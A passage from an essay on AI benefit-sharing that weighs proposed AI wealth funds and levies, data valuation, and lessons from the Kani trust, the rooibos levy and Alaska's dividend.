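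The Center Square, a news service, reports that analysts warn the tax would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive AI work abroad. The rule on companies that move offshore would limit this, but it would not stop an investor from backing a foreign developer in the first place. The threshold would also give a growing start-up good reason to turn customers away, because a company with $199 million in AI receipts would owe nothing, while one with $200 million would owe half of the company. Sanders could reduce this incentive by taking a smaller percentage from smaller companies.

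The tax does have one advantage for investment. Developers pay it in shares, so existing shareholders bear the cost, and developers keep cash they could spend on research, which a charge on revenue would take.

The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, and Munis considered it unlikely to become law.

### OpenAI's public wealth fund

Two months earlier, OpenAI had proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. On its page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI describes the ideas in the policy paper containing this proposal as "intentionally early and exploratory." The fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. Its income would probably be steadier than that of Sanders's fund, which would own only AI companies.

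The paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to decide how much anyone should pay in, as Gardels observes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. In talks with the White House, OpenAI reportedly suggested donating 1 to 5 percent of its shares, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. At the $1.25 trillion valuation, 5 percent of OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion. If the fund paid out 5 percent of that each year, each American would receive about $9 a year.

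*Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026) points out that donating a small stake before going public costs OpenAI relatively little and earns it political goodwill. The British magazine Prospect reports that Sam Altman wants Anthropic, Meta and Google to donate 5 percent too. Anthropic has already committed 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at its listing price, to its own fund.

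Gardels quotes an earlier, much larger proposal by Altman to tax companies above a certain size at 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares. If a company issued new shares equal to 2.5 percent of itself every year and the fund never sold any, the fund would own 22 percent of the company after ten years and half after about 27. The tax would therefore eventually give the fund the 50 percent that Altman told Sanders in June he could not support. A yearly charge has the advantage of leaving a company most of its shares while it is young and giving investors decades to adjust.

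### Three thousand dollars a book

Authors are a small group, but they have received far more per person than any of these funds would pay. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of September 2025 works out to just over $3,000 before legal costs for each of the roughly 480,000 pirated titles it covers. Authors usually share the money with a publisher, so if the lawyers took a fifth and the publisher took half of the rest, the author of one book would get about $1,250.

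The settlement amount was based on copyright law, not on how much a book improves a model. A US court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. Anthropic could have owed between $360 million and $72 billion for 480,000 titles, so settling was a cheap way to end a serious risk.

The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use but downloading pirated copies to build a library was not. The $3,000 therefore compensates for downloading a book illegally, not for training on it. Anthropic also bought and scanned millions of printed books, and under the same ruling it owed their authors nothing beyond what it paid for the copies.

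The settlement would be a poor guide to pricing the whole web. A payment of $3,000 for a 100,000-word book comes to 3 cents a word. At that rate, a training set of ten trillion words would cost $300 billion, or six years of OpenAI's revenue at its current level.

Voluntary deals have brought individual writers much less. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) covers 73 publicly announced sales of data for AI. Sixteen had a disclosed amount, and only six mentioned sharing revenue with the people who made the material. Only one of those six had a published figure, $2,500. Reddit had sold data licenses worth $203 million by early 2024 and passed none of the money on to the people who wrote the posts.

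Many of the sales were for a flat fee. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, agreed to about $250 million over five years. Jia and colleagues found no sign that such fees would rise if the developer used the material more or earned more from it. A flat fee protects a publisher if the developer fails, but the publisher also needs a percentage to gain from the developer's growth.

### One person's data and everyone's data

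Removing one person's posts from a model's training data would barely change its answers, because many other people wrote similar things, but without anyone's writing there would be no model. Economists call the value that one more contribution adds its marginal value. For training data, this can be close to zero even though the total value is enormous.

Suppose that the part of a model's value that comes from its data rises by $10 billion each time the number of contributors grows tenfold. Nobody has measured the true curve in dollars, but models do improve by smaller and smaller steps as developers add data. With one billion contributors, the data would be worth $90 billion. The last contributor to join would add about

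$10 billion ÷ (2.3 × 1 billion) ≈ $4.35

where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of ten. If the developer paid every contributor that amount, it would pay out $4.35 billion and keep more than 95 percent of the value. An equal split would give each contributor $90.

The difference between $4.35 and $90 comes from bargaining power. A developer that deals with people one at a time never has to offer more than $4.35, because it loses only that much if one person refuses. If everyone refused together, it would lose the whole $90 billion. The Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which people could join, would also give $90 apiece if all the contributions were alike.

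*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026), a textbook written from an Indian perspective, concludes that proposals to pay people for their data as labor fail because each person's data is worth so little. The book doesn't measure that value, but it is probably right about people who sell alone. That doesn't mean contributors as a group are owed little. Similarly, a factory can easily replace one worker but cannot run without any. For ordinary web text, a union or collecting society could ask for a percentage of revenue on behalf of all contributors, rather than start from the price of a single post.

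Some data has a high marginal value because nothing can replace it. If the radio station's 400 hours of recordings are the only ones in their language, the developer may be unable to build speech recognition without them. The station can therefore ask for nearly all the value the recordings would add to the product. That may still be a small sum, because a speech tool for 9,000 speakers will not earn much. A remedy known only to one people could be worth much more, since a successful drug can be sold worldwide.

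Jia and colleagues suggest a way to estimate the value of data before a sale. A buyer would train small models with and without a sample of the data, measure the improvement, and use it to estimate how much the full dataset would help a large model. Small contributors could bundle their data for a particular task and sell it together. The tests would cost money, and it is uncertain how well results from small models carry over to large ones. A seller might also give away much of the data's value by letting buyers test it.

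### What a national levy would bring in

India is a useful check on hopes for a data dividend because so many people would share it. As a thought experiment, Darapaneni and colleagues calculate how much a 1 percent levy on the country's whole digital economy would raise. They apply the levy to gross value added, which is the value a business creates beyond what it buys from others and includes wages as well as profits.

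India's gross value added was about 247 trillion rupees in 2022–23, and the digital economy made up 11.74 percent of it, or 29 trillion. One percent of that is 290 billion rupees, about $3 billion. Divided among 1.43 billion people, it comes to

290 billion ÷ 1.43 billion ≈ 203 rupees a year

which is a little over $2. AI is only a small part of the digital economy, so a levy on AI alone would bring each person far less.

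For comparison, the government's PM-KISAN program pays farming households 6,000 rupees a year. The levy could not pay everyone that much, but it could pay a second benefit of the same size to 48 million households. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that the case for governing data fairly rests much more on who is excluded and profiled than on a cash dividend. Their calculations support this for a 1 percent levy, but a 10 percent levy would bring in 2,030 rupees per person. A poor family of five would notice that amount, though businesses would pass on some of the cost in higher prices.

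### What the sums could pay for

The next table uses the latest figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Sanders's own estimate for his fund. It assumes each fund of shares pays out 5 percent of its value a year.

| Source of money | Yearly total | For each American | For each person alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent of OpenAI's revenue | $50 million | 14 cents | Less than 1 cent |
| 1 percent of OpenAI's revenue | $500 million | $1.45 | 6 cents |
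| Fund holding 5 percent of OpenAI | $3.1 billion | $9 | 38 cents |
| Fund holding half of OpenAI and Anthropic | $69 billion | $200 | $8 |
| Sanders's fund at $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,014 | $42 |

Only Sanders's fund would pay most people enough to matter to them. A family of four would get about $4,000 a year, roughly an eighth of the US poverty line for a family that size. That would help with rent or an emergency, but it would not replace a lost job. Divided among everyone in the world, the same money would come to $42 each, or two weeks' income for someone living on $3 a day. If the fund paid only the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, each would get more than $400 a year, which could change their lives.

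Cash payments from a charge of 1 percent or less would be symbolic. A check for $1.45 might remind people that they have a claim but would do little else.

The same money could support shared goods well. The Wikimedia Foundation spends about $200 million a year, so 1 percent of OpenAI's revenue would cover its budget more than twice. The smaller sum of $50 million is seven thousand times what the Cali Fund received in its first 20 months. At the $20,000 that the developer offered the radio station, it would buy licenses to 2,500 archives. The world has about 7,000 languages.

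Governments that want to pay for archives, moderators and new recordings could set the rate from the cost, as the WHO's members did when they charged vaccine makers half the cost of the virus network. If the work needed $400 million a year, OpenAI could cover it alone with 0.8 percent of its revenue, and developers with combined revenue of $200 billion could cover it with 0.2 percent. The companies would know in advance what the money was for and how much they would owe. But a total based on costs would stay the same if AI revenue grew a hundredfold, so contributors who believe they are owed a share of the gains would still need a fixed percentage of revenue.

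## Distributing the money

Money from a benefit-sharing scheme usually passes through a public body and then a trust before reaching community members, and it can get stuck at either. Researchers and journalists have followed the payments for years in two cases: a scheme that rewarded the Kani, a people in southern India, for a tip about a wild plant, and South Africa's levy on rooibos tea.

### The Kani trust

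In December 1987 a team of Indian scientists led by P. Pushpangadan explored the Agasthya Hills in Kerala with three Kani guides. Chaturvedi (2007), in *Intellectual Property Regime, Indigenous Knowledge System and Access and Benefit Sharing*, recounts that the scientists grew tired but the guides, who were chewing a small fruit, did not. After much persuasion the guides showed them the plant, which the Kani call arogyapacha. Down To Earth's *The miracle-makers* (1998) reported that the scientists promised the Kani a share of any profit.

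The fruit is rare, so the scientists tested the rest of the plant and found useful compounds in the leaves, which the Kani had never used. At the Tropical Botanic Garden and Research Institute (TBGRI), a Kerala state institute that Pushpangadan later ran, they combined the leaves with three other herbs in a tonic called Jeevani. In November 1996 the institute licensed the recipe for seven years to the Arya Vaidya Pharmacy, a large maker of traditional Indian medicines. The pharmacy paid a fee of 1 million rupees (about $25,000 at the time) and a royalty of 2 percent of sales at the factory price.

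No Indian law required the institute to share this income. Government laboratories normally gave 60 percent of such money to their scientists and kept 40 percent. TBGRI instead split the money equally with its scientists, who gave their half to the Kani.

The Kani had no organization that could receive the money. The institute suggested paying the state's tribal affairs department, but the Kani strongly opposed this. The institute was unwilling to hand out cash because of heavy drinking in the community. A lawyer drew up a trust, which the Kani registered in November 1997. The first 519,062 rupees reached the trust in February 1999, 27 months after the license began. Kuttimathan Kani, one of the guides, says in The Hindu's *A benefit-sharing model that did not yield desired results* that the Kani formed the trust because the scientists told them to.

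At its first meeting, the trust voted to give the three guides 50,000 rupees, about a tenth of what it had received. According to Down To Earth's *The Kani learning*, the trust used the interest on the rest to build a community hall and borrowed money to buy a jeep. When it failed to repay the loan, the bank took the debt out of the trust's deposit. Divided equally among the roughly 25,000 Kani, the first payment would have come to 21 rupees each, or about 50 cents.

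The royalties were even smaller. The pharmacy made about 12.9 million rupees' worth of Jeevani between 1996 and 2009, so the Kani share of the royalty was at most

½ × 2% × 12.9 million = 129,000 rupees

over thirteen years. Down To Earth also reports that the trust received 150,000 rupees a year in royalties, which doesn't fit its own figure for sales.

The institute had consulted only people from Chonampara, the guides' settlement, and many Kani deeper in the forest had never heard of the deal. South First reports that other settlements resented being left out. A state institute for research on tribal peoples objected to licensing the knowledge to a private company at all, and wanted the Kani to make the drug themselves. The trust was later accused of financial mismanagement, according to The Hindu.

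The Kani were also supposed to earn money by selling leaves to the pharmacy. But nobody had got Kerala's forest department to agree, and arogyapacha was not among the forest products that tribes could legally collect. The department feared that careless picking would wipe out the plant. A government program paid fifty families 1,000 rupees each to grow it, but officials seized leaves at forest checkpoints and brought criminal cases against some sellers. The pharmacy ended up buying leaves from traders in the neighboring state of Tamil Nadu.

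In 2004 the institute gave the trust two of the seven seats on a committee to negotiate a new license. The committee doubled the fee and the royalty, but the pharmacy would not sign without a reliable supply of leaves and withdrew in 2008. The trust became inactive. Four parties later agreed to revive the drug, and Down To Earth's *Elixir lost in the forest* also argues for doing so.

Chaturvedi wrote in 2007 that the trust was working well, and Pushpangadan received a United Nations award for the model in 2002. Kuttimathan went with him to the Earth Summit in Johannesburg and welcomed Canada's prime minister. Down To Earth's *Remembering Kuttimathan Kani* reports that Kuttimathan died in poverty. P. K. Anoop, a Kani doctoral student who studied the plant, said of the arrangement, "Nobody asked what the tribe really wanted." The right to sell leaves might have been worth more to the Kani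 than a larger royalty, and losing the supply of leaves also ended the royalty.

### The rooibos levy

In 2010 the South African San Council claimed a share of the rooibos trade. The companies replied that the San and the Khoi had passed on their knowledge to European settlers in the eighteenth century, and that rooibos tea had been in the public domain for about 150 years. They also argued that they were selling a dried leaf, not doing research on it. *The Rooibos Benefit Sharing Agreement* (Schroeder, Chennells and colleagues, 2019) explains why these arguments failed. The Nagoya Protocol does not cover the sale of an unchanged plant, but South Africa's biodiversity law does if the trade grew out of traditional knowledge.

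The San leaders invited the Khoi to negotiate with them in 2012, and before the two sides knew how much there would be to share, they agreed to split any benefits equally. This avoided the mistake in the hoodia agreement, which had left out the Nama, a Khoi people. The San leaders also knew of a plant research project in Chiapas, Mexico, that had collapsed over who could speak for the Maya.

The parties signed the agreement in March 2019, and the government launched it that November. Processors, which clean, dry and pasteurize the leaves, pay an annual levy of 1.5 percent of what they pay farmers. The money goes to the environment department, which passes half to a San trust and half to a Khoi trust.

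Nearly two years later, neither trust had received anything because the state had not appointed auditors for the funds, Farming Portal's *South Africa’s indigenous rooibos tea farmers seek a fairer deal* reported. The first payment came in 2022. The ten processors had paid just over 12.2 million rand (about $730,000) for the first year, and each trust received about 6.14 million rand, according to the South African Government's *Payment of benefits from rooibos to San and Khoi communities a milestone*.

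*SA's small-scale rooibos tea growers not benefitting enough* (Wynberg, Bam-Hutchison and Ives, September 2025) put the levy at about $700,000 a year. At that rate, it would have raised $2.8 million over the four years from 2022 to 2025, nearly thirty times what the San got from hoodia. The accounts are still hard for outsiders to follow. *Identity, equity, clarity — and a cup of tea* (Trapido, 2026) called for greater transparency in the rooibos agreement and two newer ones, on honeybush tea and the herb buchu.

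The San trust planned to spend its half on education, heritage and livelihoods, after helping communities set up bodies that could manage money. The Khoi trust required communities to submit a formal business plan. This makes it harder to waste money, but it favors communities where somebody knows how to write one.

Johannes Maarman, chair of the Khoi-Khoi Peoples Biodiversity Trust, wrote in its community newspaper, *Inheemse Spoor* (2026), that the trust had finished distributing funds and that the necessary councils were in place. He wrote that the next phase was to see real progress in people's lives. The same issue advertised for a part-time administrator who had no direct association with any Khoi organization. That is a sensible safeguard, but it came roughly four years after the first payment.

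Small-scale farmers in the Cederberg mountains, where rooibos grows, have the strongest complaint. Many descend from the Khoi and San, as well as from enslaved people and European settlers. Some think of themselves as "Coloured," an apartheid-era category, and feel no connection to a Khoi or San identity. The farmers joined the agreement only through the Khoi council, and not all of them accept its authority. Wynberg and colleagues report that they receive 5 percent of the benefits, which would be about $35,000 a year, and are also expected to contribute to the levy because they grow the tea.

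Wynberg and colleagues also object that the agreement has not changed who controls the industry. Companies and farmers from the white-dominated industry grow about 93 percent of the tea, and Indigenous farmers control less than 7 percent of the land. A levy of $700,000 a year could not change that, and land reform would need a different law. But the parties can change the farmers' 5 percent, since they set it themselves.

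The levy has also made older disputes over who leads the Khoi and the San matter more. A government commission had not recognized any Khoi or San leader or community in nearly five years of work, according to the Khoi trust's newspaper. Louw, a San leader who had helped negotiate the agreement, told Farmer's Weekly shortly before the first payment that "money destroys people," and that they were now forgetting about the recognition.

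### Why rooibos paid when other contracts did not

Most contracts for traditional knowledge depend on products that never reach a shop, but rooibos had been on sale for generations, so income from it could be forecast, which was not possible for hoodia. At the launch of the rooibos agreement, the environment minister, Barbara Creecy, estimated that the levy would raise about 12 million rand a year (*Launch of Rooibos Traditional Knowledge Industry-Wide Benefit Sharing Agreement*), and the first year brought in almost exactly that amount.

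The levy also covers the whole industry, so paying it doesn't put any processor at the competitive disadvantage that has discouraged payments to the Cali Fund. Only ten companies have to pay, and an administrator checks how much tea they bought. The University of Cape Town's *San and Khoi claim benefits from rooibos* explains that they negotiated because they feared losing their license to operate. They can't move elsewhere, because the plant is farmed only in the Cederberg region and, since 2014, only tea from there may legally be sold as rooibos.

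A contract for a single product can work if the product sells. In 2008 the San Council signed an agreement on sceletium, a plant that a company now sells as an extract for stress and anxiety. The company pays 5 percent of sales into a San trust, and another 1 percent to use a San logo. The San share the money equally with two communities that gave the company its main lead.

Like the rooibos industry, the AI industry has a few large companies that already sell products. But AI developers can move their training abroad, so only a levy on sales to residents would be as hard to avoid as the rooibos levy. A levy on AI revenue could also raise far more, because the rooibos levy is limited by the farm-gate price.

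### Cash, grants and upkeep

The best-known fund that pays cash is Alaska's. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral income into a permanent fund, and since 1982 the state has paid an equal dividend to every eligible resident, including children. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, and is $1,200 for 2026.

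Economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states and found that Alaska's dividend did not reduce overall employment, though more people worked part time. The money also goes directly to people rather than through a council or trust. Everyone knows how much everyone else should get, so nobody can secretly keep a neighbor's share.

The government can still reduce the total. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, to help close a budget gap. The state's supreme court upheld the cut in 2017, ruling that the legislature has to approve the money each year like any other spending. Since 2018 the state has also used the fund's earnings to pay for public services, and legislators argue every year over how to divide the earnings between services and dividends. The cuts may well have been good policy, but they show that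 residents have no secure right to a particular sum.

Cash makes little sense when the amount per person is tiny. If the San trust had divided its first rooibos payment among all 111,000 San in southern Africa, each would have received 55 rand, or about $3. The same money, given as grants, could put several students through university. But somebody has to choose the students, and those not chosen may suspect favoritism. Grants also cost money to administer, as Brazil's fund showed, and the Plant Treaty's fund has to judge applications from around the world before paying for any project.

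Spending the money on maintaining the shared resource avoids choosing which people receive it. Voices for BioJustice argues in a policy brief on rooibos that benefits should also pay for conserving the plant. Conservation would help everyone who depends on rooibos, including the large growers who already own most of the land, so descendants of people who lost that land might reasonably prefer scholarships.

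### Benefits that are not money

Benefits don't have to be financial. Beumer and Roskam (2026), in *Friends with benefits*, studied 16 agreements on plants under the Nagoya Protocol and interviewed people involved. They found 19 kinds of benefit, including shared research results, joint authorship, training for students, shared equipment and help for farmers. Sharing results was among the most common, but four interviewees said that local communities don't always gain from it. Academic findings are often hard for them to interpret or of no practical use.

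The benefits worked better when local people took part in the work or could use its results. In Guatemala, members of a community joined the research on mahogany, and an interviewee said they could use the results. In Ethiopia, a company that wanted osiris, a plant people had overharvested, agreed to build a factory and hire local workers, and one interviewee estimated that this created 125 permanent jobs. The company also supplied a manual in local languages on growing the plant. The plant's population later became more stable in regions that received the manual, although Beumer and Roskam had no comparison group to show that the manual was the cause.

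Almost all the agreements came with further promises that were not in the contract, such as help with a school or a nursery. Some companies said they couldn't say how much they would give until they knew whether the product would sell. Such promises are hard to enforce, so a community that cares about them should at least get a date and a minimum amount in writing.

Unlike royalties, non-monetary benefits can arrive before there is a product. If the hoodia agreement had paid for San students to train as chemists, they would have kept their degrees even though the drug failed.

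### Four ways to spend an AI fund

An AI fund could spend its money on cash payments, access to models, tools for neglected languages, or the archives, encyclopedias and open datasets that models learn from. The table lists how each option is likely to go wrong and what an auditor could look for.

| Use of the money | Likely capture or overhead problem | Sign that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash to individuals | Delivery costs consume small payments, and governments divert the money to their budgets | Delivery takes more than a few percent of each payment, or payments fall while the fund's income rises |
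| Free or cheap model access | Developers count ordinary marketing as a gift | The reported value is far above the cost of providing the service, and most recipients had already been using a free version |
| Under-served languages | Outside contractors and cloud companies absorb the grants | Organizations run by speakers receive less than half of the money, or speakers must pay to use the result |
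| Archives, encyclopedias and open data | Large institutions win most grants, and other funders withdraw | The same recipients win every year, or their total budgets don't grow |

One percent of OpenAI's revenue would be far too little for a worldwide dividend, but $500 million a year could pay $50 to each of ten million people. Choosing those people would require a test of poverty or of harm from AI, so the scheme would lose the simplicity that makes Alaska's dividend hard to abuse. Cash is the best choice when a fund is large and a government can count the people it serves. It also lets people decide what they need, which would have answered Anoop's complaint.

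Free model access looks more generous than it is because a developer can value it at the list price. If a company gave ten million students a subscription that normally costs $20 a month, it could report a gift of $2.4 billion a year. But if serving each student cost $3 a month, the company would spend $360 million a year, and some students would become paying customers. The company might also learn from their conversations. The roughly two billion people who aren't online would get nothing.

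Access is worth more when it meets a particular need. For the radio station, a general chatbot subscription can't replace the speech model built from its recordings. To avoid paying for a provider's advertising, a fund could buy access at cost and let schools or clinics choose the provider. It could also require a free period long enough that people don't come to depend on a tool just before they have to pay for it.

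Much of the money meant for a language can go to overheads instead of its speakers. Suppose a university far from the radio station wins $500,000 to build speech recognition for the station's language. The university takes $150,000 for administration, a cloud company gets $200,000 for computing, and engineers get $100,000. The station and the people who record and correct the speech share the remaining $50,000. If the cloud company also develops AI and pays into the fund, it gets part of its contribution back.

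Giving the grant to the speakers' own organization, which could then hire the university, would let the speakers make the decisions rather than the university. Te Hiku Media has shown that a small organization can do this work if people trust it. But few languages have a group like that, and a fund that paid only established ones would leave out the communities with the least. It could offer small grants for setting up an organization, as the San trust planned to do. Some would fail, but the fund could accept that because small expenses like the Kani trust's jeep cost far less than a failed software contract would.

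Archives, encyclopedias and open datasets are the easiest to pay because they already have staff, accounts and known costs. The largest of them are also the most likely to win grants, because an organization like the Wikimedia Foundation can employ people to write applications, while a town archive with one part-time employee cannot. A fund could reserve a share of its grants for small institutions and let them apply with a two-page form.

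A grant can also leave an archive no better off. If a fund gives a national archive $2 million a year and the government then cuts its support by the same amount, the fund has in effect paid the government. A fund could require governments to maintain their support, but it would be hard to prove why a budget had fallen.

Recipients may also become dependent on the companies they need to bargain with. The people running an encyclopedia that got half its income from AI developers would hesitate to limit those developers' crawlers or criticize their products. A levy that a public body collects and distributes carries less of this risk than direct donations, especially if the body commits the money for several years at a time. Volunteer writers may also object if the money pays only for staff, but paying them by the article would invite machine-written entries. It would be better to spend the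 money on servers, scanning old records and tools that help volunteers remove bad material.
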